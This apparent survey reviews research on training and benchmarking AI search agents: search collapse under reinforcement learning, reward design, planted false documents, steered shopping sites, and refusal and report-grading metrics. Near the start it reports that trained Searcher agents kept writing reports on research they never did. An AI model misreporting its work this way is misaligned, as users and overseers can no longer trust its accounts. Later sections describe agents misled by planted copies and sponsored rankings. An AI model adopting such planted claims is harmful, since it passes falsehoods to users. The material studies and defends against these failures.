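Between steps 300 and 400, the agents stopped searching completely. In 20,000 later test runs they did not search once, although more than 99% of the runs still contained subtasks and reports by the Searchers on research they had not done. After this collapse, the team averaged 17.8% across the test sets, compared with 28.6% for its untrained version.

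Training didn't penalize searching, so a penalty can't explain the shift away from it. The Leader even received a small bonus when its Searchers searched. One possible cause is that the model earned similar rewards with and without searching, so a disturbance in training might have tipped it from one to the other. At step 300, half the runs ended without an answer and earned nothing, but about 52% of the answers given were correct, for an overall success rate of 26.0%. Without searching, nearly every run finished and about 22% of the answers were correct, for an overall rate of 21.8%. During training, the team also produced five candidate answers at a time and earned its reward if any of them matched, so guessing from memory may have earned more reward than the table shows.

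The reward also contained little information about each Searcher's own work. Sun and colleagues point out that all the Searchers in a run share the same advantage, whether or not the Leader uses their reports. Suppose a Searcher finds the county record for the bridge, the Leader passes on a different report, and the Answerer gives 1931. Training then makes the search that found the record less likely. The problem can get worse over time, because as the queries become less informative, the final answer depends less on them, and the reward contains even less information about which queries were worth making.

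Sun and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause of the collapse, which occurred in a single training run, but comparison with other versions suggests that a lack of direct rewards for the Searchers may have contributed. The variant that collapsed gave its Searchers neither a bonus for searching nor a grade for each report. An agent with one Searcher and one Answerer was trained mainly on the final answer, but its Searcher also received a small bonus for searching at least once and a larger one for searching twice or more. It kept searching, averaging 2.86 searches per question. A Leader-led team whose Searchers got a similar bonus and a grade for each report averaged 4.45. In the proposed method, a separately trained model instead scores the Searchers' text piece by piece, and that team averaged 5.39 searches and had the best accuracy.

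Xu and colleagues trained a search agent with F1 as the reward instead of exact match. F1 gives partial credit when some of the words in an answer match the reference. The agent's accuracy and the share of questions it answered dropped sharply at the same time. Adding two small penalties of 0.1, one for a run without a search and one for a run without an answer, removed the problem. Average exact-match accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.9%, slightly above the 42.2% of an agent trained on exact match.

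Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both earning 0, and suggest that the agent avoids the effort of complex reasoning. The tie alone can't be the reason, because Yang and colleagues had the same tie in their exact-match runs and their agent nearly always guessed. Guessing also earns more on average than not answering, so the agent that stopped answering had moved to a worse policy by its own reward, which looks more like a training failure than a successful way to save effort.

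The agent also had not learned to abstain when it was unsure. Its answer rate fell, but its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed about the same. That accuracy would have risen if the agent had held back on the questions it was likely to get wrong, so it was apparently withholding good and bad answers alike.

### Why similar training gives opposite results

Small differences between training algorithms can change how much an agent searches, even when the reward is the same. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on exact match with GRPO and two older methods, PPO and REINFORCE, keeping the prompt and questions fixed. The agents averaged 1.44 searches with GRPO, 1.97 with PPO and 1.35 with REINFORCE. On single-fact questions, the REINFORCE agent searched almost exactly once and the PPO agent almost twice, yet both were right 52.0% of the time. The second search didn't improve accuracy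 on these questions, but the reward didn't penalize it either. Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's extra searches to errors in an auxiliary model that estimates how well a run is going, though they don't test this. When one search and two earn the same reward, the number of searches may depend on details of the algorithm that developers chose without considering their effect on searching.

The training questions may also affect how often an agent searches, since stopping after one search can be the best policy on easy questions. The REINFORCE agent searched more often when a question linked several facts, averaging 1.68 searches. EchoSpec used only such questions, and its exact-match agent averaged about 2.5 searches. The studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

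Model size also limits how much an agent searches. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the 3B model ended up making exactly one search per question under all three algorithms, however hard the question was. They attribute this to the model's limited ability to explore longer searches. An observer who saw only the trajectories could mistake this limitation for a preference for less work.

The effect of training on search counts also depends on how often the model searched beforehand. Qwen2.5-7B barely searched more than once before training, so almost any useful training would raise the number. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same questions, prompt and unfamiliar search engine, already searched 3.04 times. After the full EchoSpec training, it searched 2.60 times on the clean collection and did better, so research can improve while the number of searches falls. Reports that reinforcement learning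 makes agents search more or less are hard to interpret without the untrained model's count, which neither Xu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues provide.

The same agents can both stop too early and search too long. In SeekBench, trained agents often failed to answer at turns where they had good evidence. Search-R1 answered at only 8.5% of such turns, and two of the others at about 20%. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that retrieved a page naming the winner of a television contest, ignored it, kept searching for the winner and eventually gave the right name. *SAAS* also found that agents kept searching after they had sufficient evidence, and the agent in *KARL* sometimes stopped sensibly and sometimes gave up without an answer. Poor judgement about when the evidence is sufficient would produce this mixture, as would a reward that never marks the right moment to stop, but a drive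 to save effort would not produce it alone.

Effort minimization predicts fairly clearly that agents should come to search less wherever accuracy allows, even when training doesn't penalize searches. The PPO agent's useless second search on easy questions is evidence against this, and the exact-match agent doubled its searches, which doesn't support it. The team that stopped searching fits the prediction better, but it also lost accuracy and kept writing subtasks and reports for research it no longer did.

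## Experiments that plant copies and conflicting sources

Yang and colleagues planted echoes to compare agents before and after training. Other researchers plant documents to test finished models, including commercial ones that outsiders can't retrain. The experimenter controls what the sources say, changes one thing and records what happens to the answer. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) explains why this control is necessary. A one-sided report may result from what the search engine showed the agent, which documents the agent opened or when it stopped, and readers can't tell which from the report alone.

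These tests show how a trained model treats evidence, but not whether it learned this from raters' preference for decisive answers or from another part of its training.

### When a single answer is right

A test of how models handle conflict needs a standard for the right response. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 queries with an average of 9.2 search results each. They did not write the documents themselves. Two annotators instead read the results for each query and decided how they conflicted, and a third reviewed the decision. Each category has its own right response:

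| Category | Example | Right response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page says that the Titanic sailed on 10 April 1912, another says April 1912 | Answer plainly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combine the partial answers without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting benefits people with diabetes | Summarize the opposing views neutrally | 115 |
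| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure; mentioning older ones is optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a television season | Ignore the false page | 5 |

Annotators distinguished complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. The sources were incompatible for 182 queries. For 67 of these, the conflict came from outdated or false information, so a single answer was right. For example, an assistant that gives only the newest count of known exoplanets is not concealing a disagreement. Counting every unmentioned conflict as a failure would therefore exaggerate how much research is shallow.

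The assistant has to identify the kind of conflict before it can respond properly, and that may take more reading. For a query about when Toyota first came, the snippets on the results page gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. Likewise, the websites in the bridge example might be repeating a misprint, or 1931 might be the year the footpath opened, two years before the road. The assistant can answer "1933" without mentioning the websites if it has established that 1931 is a misprint, but otherwise it should mention both dates.

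Cattan and colleagues suggest that the annotators found so little misinformation because search engines push unreliable pages down the rankings. They also warn that their choice of queries affected the proportions. Still, experiments that plant falsehoods may test a situation that is fairly rare among top results, except where someone is deliberately manipulating the rankings.

The tested models generally gave accurate answers that the documents supported, but often not in the form that the type of conflict required. Prompting a model to reason explicitly about the possible conflict improved its responses substantially, which suggests that the models had some of the skill but weren't using it.

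### Ambiguous questions and misleading results

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 queries in which several kinds of conflict can occur together. The queries use names that belong to more than one person or thing. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, a model should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and ignore a document that gives 1998. The experimenters made the false documents by replacing the right answer in retrieved pages with a plausible wrong one. Each query has up to two false documents, up to two irrelevant ones, and one to three for each valid answer, so a valid answer may have no more documents supporting it than a false one.

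The best ordinary method, using Llama3.3-70B-Instruct, reached an exact-match score of only 32.60. Scores fell further as support for different answers became more uneven. Since the models received all the documents at once, stopping a search too early can't explain these failures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might do much better.

Wang and colleagues improved the results by giving each document to a separate copy of the model, having the copies debate, and asking another copy to summarize. The method is meant to keep the model from giving too much weight to how many documents support an answer, but it may also make the model too cautious. When Yang and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B on standard question sets, the model abstained 66.0% of the time, far more often than the plain model. The answers it did give were right more often (55.7% against 41.1%).

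*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions written so that a Google search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages, instead of altering documents. Each question has one verifiable answer. The hardest 111 were selected because several models, including GPT-4.1, failed them in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Those models score zero by design, so only the results for other models are informative. GPT-5 at high effort answered 15.3% correctly without search and 43.2% with it, although it could have found the published questions while browsing.

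DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate with search results than without them. Its accuracy fell from 5.4% to 1.8% on the hardest questions and from 22.4% to 11.0% on a larger set of 254. On questions in the larger set whose answers never change, it fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, so the model apparently abandoned some right answers after reading the results. Because the experimenters pasted the results into the prompt and the model never decided when to stop searching, the drop reflects how it used the evidence.

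Pham and colleagues also assembled fixed sets of documents, hiding one helpful page among 12, 20 or 30 unhelpful ones that looked relevant. Models still failed to pick out the helpful page reliably. *SealQA* grades whether the main answer is right, so it measures how well a model resolves disagreement between sources, but it doesn't test whether the model mentions the disagreement.

### Asking for caution

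If a model can report conflicts but normally doesn't, asking it to do so should help. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gave three models conflicting passages on 100 topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. One prompt didn't mention conflict. Another asked the model to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge potential conflicts, and a third gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source.

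To score a report, a language model splits it into single claims and compares each claim with each document. Let $D^+$ be the documents that support a claim at least in part and $D^-$ those that contradict it. A claim is in conflict if neither set is empty. The main score is the share of claims in conflict, so lower is better:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Caution and all perspectives | Detailed rules |
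|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.5127 | 0.5038 | 0.5019 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.5268 | 0.5096 | 0.5124 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5387 | 0.5203 | 0.5579 |

Asking for caution lowered the share by one to two percentage points, and Qwen3-32B did worse with the detailed rules than with the ordinary prompt. Taken at face value, this suggests that the skill is missing.

The scoring method may hide improvement, though. Suppose a report says, "Many websites give 1931, but the county record gives 1933." If the scorer treats this as one claim, every document supports part of it and the scorer finds no conflict. If the scorer splits it into two claims, it may count the record as contradicting the first and the websites as contradicting the second, so both are in conflict. Liu and colleagues suspect something like this happened with the detailed rules, because a model that carefully attributes each view writes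 sentences that are easy to split. The small change is therefore weak evidence that the models lack the skill.

A companion score averages the following ratio over all claims, and again lower is better:

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

When eight copied websites give 1933 and one county record gives 1931, a report that flatly states 1933 scores 0.89, and one that flatly states 1931 scores 0.11. The wrong date scores higher because the formula counts each copy as a separate document and treats all sources as equally reliable, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

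Another of their experiments suggests that the tested models can detect conflicts and use them to correct their answers, at least when a procedure forces them to compare sources and they only have to choose between two answers. Each model answered two-option questions using ten search results. It then compared its claims with the documents one by one, received a list of the conflicts it had found, and answered again. Where it had found a conflict, gemini-3.1-flash-lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. For gpt-4.1-mini, the figures were 16 of 43 and 8 of 207. A model that just changed its mind when challenged would have changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

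### Copies of one claim

Copies of a false claim can make it look settled, whereas conflicting sources at least show an agent that something is in dispute. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of copies in *Evidence Laundering*, using research agents that they did not train further. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the agents treated paraphrases of a single false claim as independent support. Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect with a filter that merges pages built on the same writing template, but more thoroughly reworded copies would probably get past it.

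Filtering out copies also doesn't supply the missing evidence. Yang and colleagues tested a different filter on an untrained Qwen2.5-7B. This filter groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups. On one of their test sets, it cut how often the model deferred to eight echoes from 57.1% to 20.5%, but the share of right answers rose only from 4.3% to 9.1%. The echoes had kept the model from seeing the primary source, and removing them afterwards did not restore it. When the collection instead held extra copies of the true passage, the filter slightly lowered accuracy.

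Following repeated claims can help. When the eight echoes stated the right answer, they raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, depending on the model. An agent that mostly sees copies of true claims does well by trusting them.

A planted falsehood is a fair test only if the agent could have discovered that it was false. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments, which gave Claude Opus 5 false records in an invented assignment task. The model had no other evidence about the assignments, so adopting the false record could count as doing the task competently. Similarly, if the county record isn't online, answering 1931 would be an understandable error for the bridge assistant, though stating the date with certainty would still be premature.

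### One document against many records

*DRNOISE* avoids that problem by keeping the evidence against the planted claim in the collection. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate entries and shipping records, or follow a separate chain of payment and gate records to the same answer, Brindle Components. The planted document, a short review in a trade publication, names Orison Fabrication instead.

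The experimenters ran five models on every task with and without the planted document:

| Model | Right without it | Right with it | Adopted the false answer after solving the task without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

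Qwen3-32B could solve few of the tasks to begin with, so its small drop doesn't indicate resistance. GPT-5.4's score also fell from 70% to 22% in a different research system, so one agent's design doesn't explain the result.

GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was available, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. All 100 of its runs retrieved the false document and at least one true record, but the number that retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45 to 16. This drop makes the research look less thorough, though the model didn't always need a complete chain to answer correctly. Without the false document, it answered about 80 tasks correctly, even though only 45 runs retrieved a complete chain.

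A formula in *DRNOISE* shows why evidence that takes several steps is at a disadvantage. Suppose refuting the false claim takes $m$ further steps, and before each step the agent has a probability $s$ of stopping. Even if every search succeeds and the agent never errs once it has the refutation, it gives the false answer with probability

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

If $s$ is 0.2, the agent is wrong 20% of the time when the refutation is one step away and 67% of the time when it is five steps away. Raising the maximum number of searches wouldn't help an agent that had already stopped.

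Further tests with GPT-5.4 bear on whether it lacked the skill of checking or failed to use it. All but the last kept the false document available:

| Condition | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the evidence | 28 |
| Instructions to distinguish summaries from records, in two versions | 67 and 64 |
| One chain of records replaced by a true report stating the answer | 63 |
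| All the relevant records supplied, with no searching | 91 |
| All the relevant records supplied, without the false document | 100 |

The score of 91 suggests that GPT-5.4 can recognize that the shortcut is insufficient when it is given the records. But because the records were supplied, the model didn't have to decide when to stop searching, so this result can't show whether it can make that decision well.

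The instructions about summaries left that decision to the agent, and it then succeeded on about two thirds of the tasks. But those instructions also nearly described the trap. A user who doesn't know what is wrong with the sources could give only the general instruction, which left 72 tasks unsolved. The agent seems to have the ability but needs an unusually well-targeted request to use it.

Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. In two of the three runs that *DRNOISE* examines closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that contradicted it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), several models consistently classified the planted material as misleading when they checked it, yet research agents could still adopt its false conclusions in their reports. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

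GPT-5.4 adopted the false claim less often when its apparent source was weak. Among tasks the model had previously solved, it adopted the claim on 54.3% when the source was a hedged, anonymous forum post, 84.0% when it was the trade review and 82.7% when it was an official audit report. The shipping records in *DRNOISE* are always right because the experimenters made them that way, but outside a benchmark it is often sensible to trust an audit over one's own reconstruction from such records.

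### What appears first

Experimenters can also keep the facts fixed and change only how the agent encounters them. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests shopping agents in simulated online stores. Each of the 52 standard tasks specifies requirements and preferences that make exactly one product the best choice. A neutral version of the store serves as the control, and another version has the same products and prices but steers customers, for example by promoting sponsored products, ranking others low and revealing some costs late. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% in the version that steers customers.

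A smaller test changed only placement, moving one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. The agent looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 after it. It bought the product in none of the runs before the move and in 48 after it. The agent had already been looking at the product and rejecting it in most runs, so the new position must have changed how it judged the product.

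The hard set has 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, at high effort, found the best product in 90% of runs in the neutral store. In the steered store, it failed in all 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on page 1 and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. Agents often said they had searched enough, in both failed and successful runs.

Li and colleagues point out that stopping after a few acceptable options, though it looks like a model doing as little as it can, is reasonable when the first results are a fair sample. The agent's mistake was to treat a ranking designed to sell particular products as neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended, when a request named two preferences without ranking them, to buy the product that was best on the preference mentioned first, out of those it had inspected. It did so in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.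 Saving effort doesn't easily explain this result, because neither choice was less work.

More reasoning helped in the smaller steered store. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90.0% at high effort, while GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium and then levelled off. A company that set a low default effort to save money could therefore cause some of these failures, but not the 50 on the hard set, where the model was already working at high effort. In *SealQA*, more reasoning didn't reliably improve GPT-5's results, perhaps because thinking longer about misleading pages doesn't give the model better sources.

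Some of the steering makes good products harder to find or inspect, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 90% success rate in the large neutral store doesn't prove that it could have succeeded in the steered one. To test this, Li and colleagues had the agent follow a procedure of defining the user's objective before browsing and verifying its choice before buying. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large steered store rose from 0% to 80%, so it already had most of the ability it needed. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached only 4.2% with the same procedure on easier tasks. Training it on runs that followed the procedure raised this to 22.9%, which suggests that it had lacked much of the skill that the larger model had but didn't use.

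## Short-answer benchmarks and the skills they leave unrewarded

Planting false documents is laborious, so developers mostly compare research agents on fixed sets of questions that anyone can run. Many of these benchmarks use questions with one short answer, because a program can easily check "1933" against a reference answer, while a long report takes a skilled reader time to grade. The same format suits reinforcement learning, which needs a grade for every attempt. Shao and colleagues, who built the research agent DR Tulu, note that most open research agents are trained on short-answer questions that software can verify.

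A good short-answer benchmark question is hard to answer and easy to check. A writer can create one by starting from the answer. For example, the writer might choose a bridge, collect details that each fit many bridges but together fit only one, and ask for its name. An agent might need dozens of searches to find the bridge, while a checker who has the name needs only a few. BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2025, uses questions of this form. Developers also generate them in bulk with synthesis methods such as WebShaper.

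Hard short-answer questions don't reward an agent for stopping early. If a question describes a bridge by five details, an agent that names the first bridge matching two of them will usually be wrong and earn nothing. But the format also gives no reward for work that leaves the answer unchanged.

### Questions without hints

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, argue that most such questions also give away part of the search. They distinguish three types, using the family of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes:

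| Type | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The question narrates the path | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? | Look up each person in turn |
| The question lists attributes | Which former footballer presents on a certain radio station and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | Find someone who fits every detail |
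| The question gives no hints | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | Work out which connections matter |

HotpotQA, one of the two collections used to train Search-R1, belongs to the first type and BrowseComp to the second. Both types also help an agent decide when to stop, either at the end of the path or when a candidate fits every attribute. A user who asks when a bridge opened gives no list of attributes to check, so an agent trained on the first two types may get little practice at judging whether it has enough evidence.

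Song and colleagues adapted ordinary questions about Wikipedia to build WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions of the third type. Software removed the direct link between the page a question mentions and the page that answers it, then found the shortest remaining chain of links. A question passed if a language model couldn't answer it from memory, could answer it using the full chain, and failed when any step was missing. Two researchers reviewed about 450 questions that passed these checks and rejected more than half, often because the chain had a logical gap or didn't address the question. A training set generated without human review could contain many similar faults.

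The agents search a copy of Wikipedia in which software has masked names, so each page in the chain can be reached only through the one before it. This lets Song and colleagues record separately whether an agent had the evidence it needed, whether it used that evidence, and whether it refused when it should have. They count evidence as sufficient if the agent visited every page in the chain, could supply the missing facts from memory when asked directly, or had another route to the answer.

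Let $S$ be the questions for which the agent had sufficient evidence and $I$ the rest. Let $A$ be the questions it answered, $A_c$ those it answered correctly and $N$ those it refused. The scores for using evidence and for justified refusal simplify to

$$F_{\mathrm{use}} = \frac{2|A_c \cap S|}{|S|+|A|}, \qquad F_{\mathrm{refusal}} = \frac{2|N \cap I|}{|N|+|I|}$$

The refusal score falls both when the agent answers without evidence and when it refuses despite having it. Across 25 models, it ranged from 0% to 54%, and Song and colleagues call justified refusal nearly absent. Working back from their percentages gives the number of questions behind four of the scores:

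| Model | Right answers out of 200 | Refused without sufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 112 | 3 of 58 | 3 of 142 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 2 of 42 | 1 of 158 |
| Grok-4 | 101 | 19 of 52 | 30 of 148 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 27 | 58 of 91 | 66 of 109 |

"Nearly absent" fairly describes the two OpenAI models. Doubao-1.6-Flash has the best refusal score, but it refused almost as often with sufficient evidence (61%) as without it (64%). If it had refused all 200 questions, its refusal score would have risen to about 63%. Song and colleagues' combined score doesn't reward refusing everything, because they multiply it by the share of questions with sufficient evidence. Grok-4 distinguished the two situations better than Doubao did and still gave as many right answers as GPT-5, so some caution is compatible with a high score.

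The counts also show why a model might not refuse. o3-Pro answered 55 questions without sufficient evidence and got 29 of them right, so guessing was well worth it under a score that gives nothing for refusing. This high success rate also suggests that the test for sufficient evidence is sometimes too strict, and Song and colleagues give credit elsewhere for 14 of o3-Pro's answers that combined a short search with memory. In other cases the test may be too lenient. The husband of Kane's brother's stepmother is normally the brother's father, but he is Kane's father only if the brothers have the same father, which the chain doesn't establish.

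Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent trained mainly on short answers, did not decline any of the 93 questions for which it lacked evidence. Qwen3-30B-Think, a general model of similar size from the same company, declined 6 of its 87 such questions. The difference is consistent with short-answer training discouraging refusal, but the models may differ in other ways, and both did poorly.

Models have weaknesses besides refusal. Even with sufficient evidence, o3-Pro answered only 83 of 142 questions correctly. Sometimes a model couldn't combine the pages it had visited with facts it already knew. Other times it could answer when given only the relevant pages, but failed when it also had everything else it had read. Stopping early doesn't explain either problem. The first was more common on average, by about ten percentage points, though GPT-5 had more trouble with the second.

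Song and colleagues also had the agent split its proposed answer into claims and check each one against a stored source. With DeepSeek-R1, this procedure raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 25% and the score for using evidence from 15.6% to 23.8%. The refusal score fell from 18.8% to 18.0%, even though the procedure explicitly tied refusal to incomplete verification. Checking claims may therefore improve answers without teaching an agent when to withhold one.

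### Four skills that one answer cannot show

A score for a single short answer gives no credit for several things that a careful researcher does:

- Reporting a conflict. Two trials of a drug reach opposite results, and the agent finds both. If the reference answer is "effective", an agent that also describes the second trial earns no more than one that ignores it.
- Weighing source quality. One agent takes the year 1933 from the county record and another from an anonymous forum post. Both earn 1.
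- Covering a subject. A user asks why the bridge took six years to build, and the reasons were a flood, a strike and a bankrupt contractor. A question writer who needs one answer has to ask something narrower, such as which contractor went bankrupt.
- Saying that no answer exists. A user asks who collected the first toll on a bridge that never charged one. If every question in a benchmark has an answer, saying so is never correct.

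Better questions could fix part of this problem. Trainers can include unanswerable questions and accept "no answer" as the reference, much as Yang and colleagues did when they deleted the evidence. They could also ask whether two documents agree, which has a one-word answer. However, an agent can learn to answer that question without learning to point out disagreements when nobody asks.

Coverage is harder to test with short answers. One approach is to ask for a complete set of items and count how many the agent finds. DeepSearchQA, a 2026 benchmark, does this on the open web, but the items still have to be short enough to verify.

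### Finding everything relevant

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage without asking for an answer. It shows the agent only the introductory summary of a thorough document, then counts how many of the document's passages the agent's queries retrieve. The test uses 120 Wikipedia articles, with about 46 passages each, and 80 surveys of machine-learning research, with about 103 each. A query retrieves every passage whose measured similarity in meaning to the query is high enough. All agents have the same number of queries.

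The best agents found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of those in the surveys. Depending on the model, agents found 10–19% of the passages in biomedical articles and 40–68% of those in articles about cars. A user is likely to care more about a gap in a biomedical article.

The low totals partly reflect the test. In one example, a precise query about a sports car's acceleration and weight retrieved the right passage with a similarity of 0.697. The cutoff was 0.65, and a cutoff of 0.70 would have returned nothing. Even when Kim and colleagues showed the agents where the missing passages belonged in the document, the best result on Wikipedia was 57.6%. The "under half" figure therefore measures performance with this search tool, and an agent on the open web could do better or worse.

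How the software stored the agent's findings also made a large difference. Qwen3-235B found 27.5% of the Wikipedia passages when it could see its full history of queries and results, and 41.0% when it saw each retrieved passage only once. With the full history, the agents' queries soon became repetitive. A content filter on Alibaba's cloud service also made Qwen's results unusually low on articles about Chinese history. Someone who saw only the thin coverage might have blamed the model's training for either problem.

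The agents ran until their queries were used up, so the results can't show whether they would have stopped too soon. But Kim and colleagues also gave each model sets of retrieved passages and asked it to estimate what share of the document they covered. An agent that decides when to stop needs roughly this ability. For four of the six models, always guessing the average would have been more accurate. All six overestimated coverage when the passages covered almost nothing, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often reported near-complete coverage in those cases.

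Kim and colleagues turned the estimates into ranges that contain the true share 90% of the time. If a model estimates a share $\hat{c}$, the range is

$$[\hat{c}-\hat{q},\ \hat{c}+\hat{q}]$$

where $\hat{q}$ comes from the model's errors on other examples. An agent can use the lower end to decide when to stop. For GPT-oss-120b, the most accurate of the six, $\hat{q}$ was 0.378 on Wikipedia, so even an estimate of 100% would guarantee only about 62% coverage. For Gemini 2.0 Flash it was 0.742, and the same estimate would guarantee about 26%.

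This supports the explanation that models stop at the wrong time because they can't tell how much they are missing. But the models tested were mostly small or old, and current ones may judge this better. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare models before and after training, so their results can't show whether training on short answers weakened this ability or never developed it.

### Whether short-answer training carries over to reports

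If short-answer training leaves important skills unrewarded, agents trained that way should do poorly when a user wants a full report. Shao and colleagues tested this by comparing DR Tulu, which has 8 billion parameters, with other open agents on four long-answer benchmarks. DR Tulu first learned from demonstrations that included both reports and short answers, then was trained with reinforcement learning only on questions that call for long answers.

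Its reward came mainly from rubrics that changed during training. Before training, a language model searched the web for each question and wrote criteria from what it found, which stayed in use throughout. At each training step, the model also compared the agent's latest attempts and added criteria for strengths the rubric did not yet reward or faults it did not yet penalize. Software then removed any added criterion on which all the attempts scored the same and kept those on which their scores differed most.

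This method helps the rubric keep up with the agent, but it could miss a skill that the agent never shows. If none of the agent's attempts mentions that sources disagree about the bridge, every attempt would score 0 on a new criterion for mentioning it, and the software would remove that criterion.

The table gives average scores on the four benchmarks. DR Tulu is the only open agent that cites its sources, and one benchmark weights citations heavily, so the last column averages the other three benchmarks.

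| Agent | All four benchmarks | Without the citation-heavy one |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, after rubric training | 65.6 | 58.0 |
| DR Tulu, demonstrations only | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| WebExplorer (8B) | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools, no further training | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| WebThinker (32B) | 28.9 | 27.7 |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| ASearcher (7B) | 10.3 | 4.7 |

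DR Tulu leads Tongyi DeepResearch by 15.6 points across all four benchmarks, but by only 6.8 when the benchmark that rewards citations most is excluded. Tongyi also learned mainly from short answers, yet on the other three benchmarks it scored slightly higher than DR Tulu had after its training on demonstrations. Only Search-R1 and ASearcher scored very low. A model trained mainly on short answers can clearly still write a decent report.

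The comparison also mixes research skill with writing skill. Search-R1 learned to reply in a few words, and a report that short will satisfy few criteria even if the search was good. WebThinker's average rose from 28.9 to 50.2 without further training when it ran in a mode with a fixed procedure for writing reports. Difficulty writing at length therefore probably explains some of the apparent failure to transfer research skills.

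Shao and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on DR Tulu's demonstrations, using the same starting model throughout. Leaving out the long answers substantially lowered scores on long-form questions. Leaving out the short answers barely affected those scores but noticeably hurt performance on short-form questions. Short demonstrations alone therefore don't seem to teach an agent to write good reports. This result comes from training on demonstrations, however, and may not hold for reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

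Skills did transfer from long questions to short ones. Rubric training used only long questions, yet DR Tulu's average on three sets of short questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Most of the gain came from one set that requires browsing websites, where its score rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. Learning to gather more material for a report apparently also helped the agent find single facts.

### What report benchmarks give credit for

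A benchmark for reports can reward an agent for disclosing uncertainty or conflict, but only if its scoring rules include this. The main ones score the following:

| Benchmark | What it scores | Credit for uncertainty or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions, readability | Only if the criteria for a particular task ask for it |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Recall of information, analysis, presentation | Only if a particular criterion asks for it |
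| ResearchRubrics | Explicit and implicit requirements, synthesis, references, communication, following instructions | Only if a particular criterion asks for it |
| GeneticDiseasesQA | Final answer, support for claims, quality of evidence, synthesis of evidence | Yes, for a statement about how sources relate |

GeneticDiseasesQA, which Shao and colleagues wrote with medical experts, comes closest to rewarding a report for noting that its sources disagree. One of its four scores measures whether a report describes the relationship between its sources, so a statement that two studies agree or disagree would count. But the benchmark has only 47 questions, all about genetic variants that cause disease.

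DeepResearch Bench compares each report with a reference report. If the two receive scores $S_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the result is

$$100 \times \frac{S_{\mathrm{tgt}}}{S_{\mathrm{tgt}}+S_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

so a report as good as the reference gets 50. Gemini's research product wrote the references in April 2025. If a reference doesn't mention that its sources conflict, a new report can leave this out too without falling behind. The benchmark also has a separate test of whether cited pages support the claims attached to them, but this doesn't establish that the pages are reliable.

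*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,593 human-written criteria to grade reports written in response to 101 requests. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, and a language model judges whether a report satisfies it fully, partly or not at all. The score is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the positive weights for a report on the bridge add up to 60, and one criterion, with weight 3, is that the report mentions the dispute over the opening year. Leaving out the dispute lowers the score by 5 points out of 100, which an agent could recover by covering another topic.

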